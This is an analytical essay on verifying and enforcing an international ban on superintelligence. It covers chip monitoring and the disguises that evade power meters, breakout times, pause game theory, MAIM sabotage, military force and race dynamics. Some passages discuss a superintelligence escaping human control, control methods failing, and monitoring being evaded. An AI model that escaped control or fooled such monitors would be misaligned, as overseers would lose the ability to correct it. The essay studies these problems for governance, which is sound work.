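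Kimpson's method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out a permitted activity, the alarm usually sounded almost constantly during that activity, so inspectors would have noticed the omission. But when the recording contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally run training themselves to test the alarm. Even a working alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which might be innocent.

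Reports from the chips themselves raise a different problem, because the owner controls the computer that sends them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that owners can't tamper with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could be attached to existing chips to prevent tampering, and estimate that developers could probably design and test one version in under two years. An outside power meter requires less trust in the owner's equipment but provides less detail.

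Evading a power meter might also require much more computing. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, and only one, in an extreme form, defeated the detector, hiding up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. The detector still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way within a day. In small experiments, the same disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. A violator who needed twice as much computing would have to hide either more chips or the same chips for longer.

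Another method is to make data centre owners record everything their chips do. Inspectors would then repeat a sample of the work in another data centre that both governments trusted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, which would give inspectors evidence to compare with the owner's record.

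Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of those hours, the missing time would be enough for about eight training runs at the MIRI draft's limit, assuming the chips worked at half speed. To rule out one such run, they would have to account for more than 99.3 per cent of the time. Scher and Thiergart accept that this kind of argument is difficult to make for most methods.

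It may be easier to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. If a group's outside connection carried one megabyte a second, it could send users 250,000 words or pieces of words a second, at four bytes each. But if several groups trained a model with 100 billion parameters together, sending one full update at two bytes per parameter would take more than two days, and training takes thousands of updates. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code, although training methods that send less data would make it less effective.

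None of these methods can show whether somebody is training a question-answerer or an agent, so an agreement that allowed only one of them would still need inspectors to examine code, data and finished models. Secure hardware could help confirm that the model inspectors tested is the one in use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current tests can establish many of a model's important properties.

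### Detecting forbidden research

Research into better algorithms is harder to detect because much of it needs little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that researchers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to develop about half of the methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at large scale, so inspectors are more likely to detect the work at that stage.

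Inspectors can also monitor people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI. He lists 28 ways to verify or encourage compliance, and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers anonymity, money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

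International inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from each researcher's own country present to prevent mistreatment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. It also lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a powerful government would open a sensitive site.

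Known AI companies would be easier to monitor than secret projects. Inspectors could work there permanently, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power stations since 1978. An AI could search a company's code for forbidden methods and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to make sure that the search covered all the code and that nobody could trick the AI. They could also test the company's models for improvements that its declared work did not explain.

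Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Many researchers would obey the law, and investors would probably withdraw. The estimate applies less to a secret government project, whose staff might have official protection and believe they were serving their country.

Automation weakens methods that rely on a small number of human experts. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people then has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed within a year. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only ten people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The smaller project also leaves fewer people to interview and fewer job changes for intelligence agencies to notice.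 The AIs that replace the researchers are easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on home computers.

Scher points out that automation also helps inspectors, because constantly monitoring an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person. Inspectors could examine what AIs at declared sites were working on, or restrict those sites' chips to approved models. But these measures help only if inspectors know where the chips are. The fourth link in the chain therefore depends more and more on the first two as AI takes over research.

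### When violations are rare

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 data centres and five of them secretly run forbidden training. The inspectors test each one once, with the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for ordinary runs. If π is the share of sites that are guilty, d the chance of detecting a guilty one and f the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent one, the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

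P(guilty | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

If 0.05 per cent of sites are guilty (π = 0.0005), and a test flags 98.9 per cent of guilty sites (d = 0.989) and 3.06 per cent of innocent ones (f = 0.0306), only 1.6 per cent of the flagged sites are guilty. Among 10,000 sites, inspectors would probably find all five guilty ones, but they would also have to investigate about 306 innocent ones.

They could investigate only the sites that also fail a second test. Suppose this test detects 96 per cent of guilty sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones, like the power meter in the simulation:

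| | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Genuine alarms | Chance of missing at least one guilty site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 4.9 of 5 | 306 of 9,995 | 1.6% | 5% |
| Both tests | 4.7 of 5 | 3 of 9,995 | 61% | 23% |
| Both tests, if a disguise cuts the first test's detection rate to 43 per cent | 2.1 of 5 | 3 of 9,995 | 40% | 99% |

Investigating only sites that fail both tests removes almost all the false alarms, but makes the inspectors over four times as likely to miss a guilty site. If missing one would be disastrous, they should investigate any site that fails either test and accept the extra work. If each investigation caused a diplomatic crisis, they might prefer to wait until a site fails both.

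The second row also assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, which is doubtful because both measure power. An innocent activity that resembles training in one test may well resemble it in the other. If half of the sites that the first test wrongly flagged also failed the second, the inspectors would still have to investigate 153 innocent sites. A tip from an employee would be a more useful second source of evidence because its mistakes have different causes. No test can flag a data centre that the inspectors do not know about.

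### Secrecy and proving an absence

Governments faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a tremor. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than figures from technical experts. Inspections also created opportunities for spying.

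Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, three inspections have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 35 per cent chance. If five of the tremors are tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 60 and 92 per cent. Neither three nor seven inspections could rule out a single secret test, but either number would have made repeated cheating risky.

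The two countries failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly limit huge data centres and leave out small experiments, because inspectors can see only the data centres. Many arms control agreements avoid the difficulty of inspection by having no oversight at all. Uppsala University (2026) puts the share at nearly 40 per cent.

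Daley argues that the problem is worse for AI because each part of the problem aggravates the others. Inspectors need access to show that a country is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival might exploit in a war. If the country restricts access to protect its secrets, doubts about its compliance remain, and political opponents at home can use them to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them work out secrets from the same data, so it does not solve the problem.

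The power meters and chip measurements described above do not expose a model's parameters or training data, while code reviews and interviews may expose a great deal. The less intrusive methods generally make deception easier or leave more unexplained. A reasonable compromise would be to monitor every large site with simple measurements and allow intrusive inspections only after an alarm, but a country could still refuse access after an alarm.

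Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop developing AI. This might be easier to accept than a halt, though a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would still have a reason to refuse. The agreement also would not prevent anyone from building an unconstrained system.

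Under any agreement, finding no violations is only partial evidence that there are none. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret project, and that inspections would find such a project 70 per cent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to:

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7 per cent

More inspections would reduce the doubt further if each had an independent chance of finding a hidden project. But a project that was well hidden last year is probably still well hidden this year, so the doubt may never entirely disappear.

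Whether 7 per cent is acceptable depends on what the hidden project could do. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That is sound advice when a small violation changes little, as when a country with thousands of warheads hides a few more. It is less reassuring for superintelligence, because a single successful project might cause a catastrophe. But a project that must stay small to stay hidden may also need years to succeed, which gives inspectors more chances to find it.

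## What could stop a violator

Detecting a violation helps only if governments still have time to act on it. Enforcement therefore works only if:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability after starting to cheat. If inspectors take four months to find a secret project and governments take three more to stop it, they can stop only projects with a breakout time of more than seven months.

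### What shortens the breakout time

The breakout time depends heavily on what the violator already has. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, but suppose it is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the level of Aguirre's cap, and that the violator runs H100 chips at half of full speed:

| What the violator starts with | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 10,000 hidden chips | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 chips seized from monitored data centres | 7.7 months |
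| The 100,000 chips and a stored model that already embodies 90 per cent of the training | 23 days |
| The chips, the stored model and algorithms that need a third as much compute | 8 days |

The MIRI draft would leave existing chips and models in use, so a government that expelled the inspectors would already have both. Everyone would know about the violation the same day, but they might have only three weeks to respond. They would have years to respond to a hidden project, but may not know about it for most of that time.

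The argument for dismantling chips rather than monitoring them is that a government without chips would have to make or smuggle new ones before it could start training. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used both approaches. Iran admitted inspectors, and it also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. The US government estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

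Dismantling AI chips would do much more harm, because the same chips run the limited AI that an agreement is supposed to preserve. It also would not erase stored models or researchers' knowledge of better algorithms. The MIRI draft calls for only departing states to surrender or disable their large clusters, and a state leaving to build superintelligence is the least likely to comply.

### Why a pause has a clock

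The breakout time can also shrink during a pause that everyone respects. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause by a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan wants to test proposals such as "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, its monthly progress is:

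a + δG

Here a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

A follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up if diffusion at first contributes about four times as much to its progress as its own research does. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI models improve, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

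Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of it. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader's capability lead stays the same, but it has less time to react.

Gan then asks whether both governments would accept the pause and keep to it. In the main example, each country receives these payoffs before it pays for monitoring:

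| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless only one advances and gets it all. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2 and developing AI reduces it by 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both advance and get 1.0 each.

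Monitoring can change this. A government that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If q is the chance of catching a cheater in time, cheating does not pay when:

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32 per cent. As the catch-up time shrinks, monitoring has to be more intensive to give the same chance, and so costs more. A government will pay at most 1.5 for it, the difference between a mutual pause and a race. Gan's general condition is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, this works as follows:

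| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and enough monitoring starts to cost governments more than they gain from it. They could still buy it, but they would rather race. This is what Gan means by saying that agreements "have a clock".

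The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
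| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. With cheaper monitoring, the period the model covers ends at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Gan presents the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, not estimates, so month 18.9 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. The fall in catch-up time depends on fewer assumptions. It happens because compute grows, so it would stop if governments also stopped adding chips. This is a good reason to limit chip production during a pause, as the MIRI draft would allow.

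Gan also assumes a follower that overtakes the paused leader has won a decisive advantage, which may be too pessimistic. In the same example, a leader that ignored the cheating for all 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first, because it has far more compute.

The example is optimistic in other respects. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from cooperating.

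The leader responds to cheating by restarting its own programme, which is also a poor response for anyone who mainly fears a catastrophe, because it raises the chance of one from 20 to 40 per cent. When Gan assumes that a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The more dangerous the technology is, the more governments need a response that stops the violator.

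### Export controls, sanctions and sabotage

The mildest response is to deny a violator supplies. Export controls work best before any violation, because they lengthen the time a future violator would need. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for limits on hardware, raises its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months, so keeping methods secret may delay a violator more than restricting chips. Neither measure does much against a government that already has enough chips and a good model.

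Scher and colleagues also propose economic sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting a superintelligence project if these fail. Sanctions on Iran helped produce the 2015 nuclear agreement, but only after years of pressure. The United Nations imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea has tested five more weapons since. Sanctions may persuade a government not to start a project, or make one too expensive for a small country, but they are unlikely to stop a project that needs only months.

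Sabotage is faster. Spies could corrupt a training run, hackers could damage chips, and agents could cut the power to a data centre. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that such attacks usually delay a project rather than end it. Developers who notice the corruption can return to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Destroying 11 per cent of the chips in a 7.7-month project would delay it by about a month. Repeated attacks might delay it further, although the developers would also learn to defend themselves.

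### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a plan, centred on sabotage, to prevent any country from dominating the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this in advance, so none has much reason to try.

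A state would escalate its attacks gradually, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally to wider hostilities. It would start small to give the rival a chance to stop. A minimal version of this threat needs no treaty, because states can already spy on and sabotage one another. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a treaty toothless without such a threat.

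*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for superpowers and non-proliferation in the strict sense for terrorists and other rogue actors. The non-proliferation measures would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. Treating the two groups differently makes sense, because a threat to bomb a data centre would do little to deter a terrorist who has already downloaded a model.

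Critics doubt that a government could tell when to attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggests a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without people. MIRI replies that automation increases gradually, so there may never be an obvious moment to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so a spy would have to judge how much of the work people still do.

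A more precise red line might not be better. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a limit on the number of chips is fairly concrete, but better algorithms can make it ineffective.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it must be, and no state has tested that threshold. They add that states could clarify their red lines through talks and early, limited acts of sabotage. The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because a laboratory can automate its research without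 anyone outside noticing, while everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want inspections as well, and argue that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI's analysis calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see. That objection is only partly right, because spies can see some of what a state is doing without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are huge and hot, and that security at most laboratories is lax. But laboratories can improve their security, and a state whose laboratories did so would have less reason to fear sabotage or accept inspections.

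Abecassis thinks that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years. Rivals who need two months to detect a recursion and two more to respond would have enough time if it takes nine months, but not if it takes three weeks. Nobody has observed a recursion, so a cautious government would want a red line that a violator crosses much earlier. Abecassis suggests restricting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These restrictions would be easier to monitor, but they would also delay some useful AI.

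Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its project. The state loses the project if it stops and loses little more if it is sabotaged, so even with a 10 per cent chance of getting through, it may as well try. To make trying worse than stopping, rivals would have to threaten other things the state values, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if a state goes ahead, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else.

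That protection also creates a danger. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to avoid hardening their AI projects so much that rivals feel threatened. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's other goal of keeping models safe from thieves, since many measures that keep out criminals would also keep out a rival's spies.

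Mutual vulnerability would also differ from nuclear deterrence, in which a state that strikes first has to fear retaliation. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is 50 per cent, and 1,920 when it is 5 per cent. The paper assumes that a country that wins the AI race dominates everyone, so nobody can retaliate and no comparable risk restrains it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because rivals act before the project succeeds. This is a fair answer, but it requires rivals to see the danger and act within the breakout time.

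In his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that even advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never fully test its plan, and the defender could use decoys, move its missiles unpredictably or deliver bombs by other routes. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind can still protect itself and has less reason to start a war over AI. But his argument is about a state that controls its AI, so it does little to reassure anyone who expects the AI to escape control and threaten both countries.

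Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks that leaders' beliefs will matter more than the facts. A government might attack a rival if it wrongly expected the rival's AI to disarm it. Mueller also warns that a state may be hard to deter if it expects its sabotage to remain secret, although attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes making AI infrastructure resilient so that attacks on it achieve less. This would make war over AI less likely but would also make a dangerous project harder to stop.

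### Force as a last resort

In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He and Soares defend this position in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first argue that force would rarely be necessary, because a leader who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the leader's own family, would have no more reason to build it than to start a nuclear war.

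Some leaders might disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who sees a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. They want the other major powers to warn this leader very clearly that they would treat the project as a threat to their own survival. If the leader continued anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, and even war if the leader chose to escalate. Clear warnings matter because the worst outcome short of superintelligence would be a war that both sides had expected to avoid.

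Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a threat from a broad coalition that has banned superintelligence for its own members, whereas under MAIM rival superpowers would threaten each other. A ban that also binds its enforcers is easier to justify, and the violator has less reason to suspect that the ban is a trick to keep it weak.

The case for force is strong if its advocates are right about the danger. Suppose a strike would halve the chance that a project kills everyone, but has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If the project has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, the strike removes 45 percentage points of that risk. If the project has only a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the strike removes one point and adds five points of risk of a nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so it would be less bad than everyone dying, but many people who accept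 the lower estimate would reasonably oppose the strike.

Governments would also have to be right that a violation was taking place. The United States and its allies justified invading Iraq in 2003 by saying it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors then found no stockpiles. Intelligence about AI could easily be worse, since forbidden training can be hard to recognise from outside. A coalition might act too late if it waited for certainty, but acting on suspicion would risk bombing a legitimate computing centre, such as one used for weather forecasting.

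Force is least likely to work against the countries most likely to build superintelligence. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They think either could risk war if the other's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by the time the danger was visible enough to justify war, the breakout might be nearly complete.

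### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Both comparisons date from 2025, before much of the evidence about the results appeared.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days that June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known uranium-enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not opened to inspection. Air power can work well against targets like these, which contain large, expensive equipment at known sites.

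They also ended much of the monitoring. By November 2026, Iran had not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to any of the bombed sites. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran had also not let inspectors visit the Isfahan plant or see its design plans. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

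The uranium itself is a bigger worry. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. That is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

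The United States and Israel began a second campaign on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first. In July, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, still believed that the uranium was at Iran's nuclear sites, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. By 18 November, he was saying that the agency did not know where the uranium was and that Iran now linked the inspectors' return to a wider deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the American, British, French and German governments had demanded access.

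Force can lengthen a violator's breakout time but also delay detection. Destroying Iran's plants almost certainly lengthened its breakout time, since Iran needs centrifuges to turn its stockpile into material for a bomb, though nobody outside Iran can say with confidence by how much. But without inspectors, a secret effort to rebuild the plants would also take longer to detect.

The same could happen with AI. Data centres, like the enrichment plants, are large, costly and hard to hide. Model weights are like the missing uranium, except that a government can copy them in hours and keep them in many places. Bombing every large data centre in a country might delay its project by years if the country could not replace the chips. If it could buy or rent chips elsewhere, it could resume from its last saved model.

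Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, but Iraq then expanded a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors dismantled only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so their cases are more relevant to stopping a smaller country that rejects an AI agreement than to stopping the United States or China.

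## Whether states would agree

Force is least likely to work against the United States and China, so a limit on unconstrained AI would last only if both governments wanted to keep it. That depends on what each thinks it could gain by racing, how dangerous it thinks the race is, and what it expects the other to do.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. Each values sole control of a superintelligence at 10, a world where nobody builds one at 6, and a world where a rival controls one, or where one escapes control, at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first loses control of its superintelligence with probability p. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − p) to a state, and racing against a rival is worth 5(1 − p).

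A government that puts p at 10 per cent faces these payoffs:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 6 | 0 |
| The state races | 9 | 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 4.5, although both would prefer 6.

If the government puts p at 60 per cent, the payoffs change:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
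|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 6 | 0 |
| The state races | 4 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. As in the earlier games between developers and countries, each side now does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

Only the states' belief about the danger changes between the two tables; they are no friendlier or less ambitious. The game changes at p = 40 per cent, where 10(1 − p) equals 6. That figure depends on the invented payoffs. A government that valued an escaped superintelligence at −10, because extinction is worse than defeat, would switch at 20 per cent.

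Both governments have to believe in the danger. If one puts p at 60 per cent and the other at 10, the second will race whatever the first does. If the first realises this, it will race too, because 2 is better than 0.

Even in a stag hunt, a state needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, the confidence it needs is:

q = 5(1 − p) / (6 − 5(1 − p))

The required confidence is 85 per cent if p is 45 per cent, 50 per cent if p is 60 per cent, and 20 per cent if p is 80 per cent. A government that fears the technology more therefore needs less verification. The inspections in the earlier example, which left a 7 per cent doubt about a secret project, would be good enough for any government that put p above about 42 per cent.

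A state that is ahead needs more confidence that its rival will comply before it agrees to limits. If p is 60 per cent and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, the leader has to be 62 per cent sure that its rival will comply, while the rival has to be only 29 per cent sure of the leader's compliance. This may be one reason China has recently sounded keener on joint limits than the United States.

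### Whether racing makes a state safer

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two premises that people who favour racing usually accept. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, racing threatens the state that does it in three ways.

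One danger of racing is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it succeeded, much as under MAIM. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, could not see the project, or thought they would win. Rivals' ignorance would contradict the second premise, that states understand superintelligence. A project of that size is difficult to hide. If rivals think they can win, they are close behind, which leaves no time for safety. Better security would make it harder for rivals to keep up by spying, but it would also give them more reason to bomb the project.

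The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely, though they don't estimate the probability. To stay ahead of everyone else's AI, the first superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail before anyone could replace them.

The few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it beat China.

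The third argument gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter a ruler who expects to be one of the few in charge. The first depends on rivals being willing to attack a nuclear power, which they may judge too risky. The argument about control seems the strongest of the three, because an escaped superintelligence would be as bad for the ruler as for anyone else.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would still race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will prefer the 10 per cent risk. An agreement could reverse this choice by making a Chinese project less likely.

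The choice also depends on whether domination is as bad as extinction. If a Chinese system were equally likely to escape, holding back would carry a 2 per cent risk of escape and an 18 per cent risk of domination. Holding back would then be better for any government that thought extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

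People who want the United States to keep its lead reply that a rival may race regardless of any promises, and in both tables the best response to a rival that races is to race too. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it. They also quote Dario Amodei, who in 2024 wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve military superiority through AI. That year, a congressional commission recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project.

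The best argument for a lead is that it gives the leader time. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but if two countries are level, a week's delay would put either one behind. A leader could even use the time to develop limited systems. But each delay shortens the lead, so two 90-day delays would use up a six-month lead unless the follower slowed down too.

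Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state can keep its lead in AI without racing to superintelligence. But a rival may not be able to tell the difference. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they cite research suggesting that arms control works best for such technologies. This now looks optimistic, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell general-purpose models to the public and can train a successor in the same data centres.

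Their argument also gives a government that rejects the first premise little reason to agree. If AI brings growing economic and military benefits but no sudden victory, each step may look profitable and fairly safe. Governments could then stay in the prisoner's dilemma until they had built AI they couldn't control.

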